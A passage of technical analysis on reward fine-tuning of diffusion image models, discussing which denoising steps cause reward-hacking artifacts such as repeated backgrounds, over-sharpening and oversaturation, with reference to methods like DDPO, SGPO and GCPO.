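Natural images contain much more broad structure than fine detail, so the image's strength falls with frequency at a rate set by $\alpha$, while the noise is equally strong at all frequencies. With $\alpha = 2$, image and noise are equally strong at $|k| = (1-t)/t$. That frequency rises from 0.11 at $t = 0.9$, near the start of denoising, to 9 at $t = 0.1$, near the end, so the finest recoverable detail becomes 81 times finer.

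If training exploits whatever each step controls, early steps should produce repeated poses, layouts and backgrounds, and late steps should produce artificial textures and excessive sharpness. Oversaturation is harder to attribute to particular steps, because overall colour is part of an image's broad structure, which suggests the early steps, but many later steps could each increase saturation a little.

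The published examples fit this pattern only loosely. DDPO's repeated grassy backgrounds look like an early-step exploit, and the AdaScope paper describes sharp but distorted features as a typical hack. These examples come from models trained on all their steps, so they don't show which steps were responsible. In SGPO's experiment, adding the late-stage reward to the middle-stage reward improved the match to the prompt but slightly lowered the Inception Score. When the early-stage reward was also present, adding the late-stage reward raised the Inception Score. Neither result links a loss of variety to a particular stage.

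Swapping models partway through an image gives more direct evidence of which steps cause the damage. GCPO, which groups steps into chunks, uses the original model for the last 20 of 50 steps because this reduced hacking. That suggests some of the damage arises late. Starting with the original model and finishing with the trained one could show whether lost variety comes from the early steps.

Restricting training to some steps is a less precise test than swapping. One network performs all the steps, with the noise level as an input, so an update based on middle steps also changes the network's output at early and late steps. AdaScope can therefore alter textures without training on the steps that produce them.
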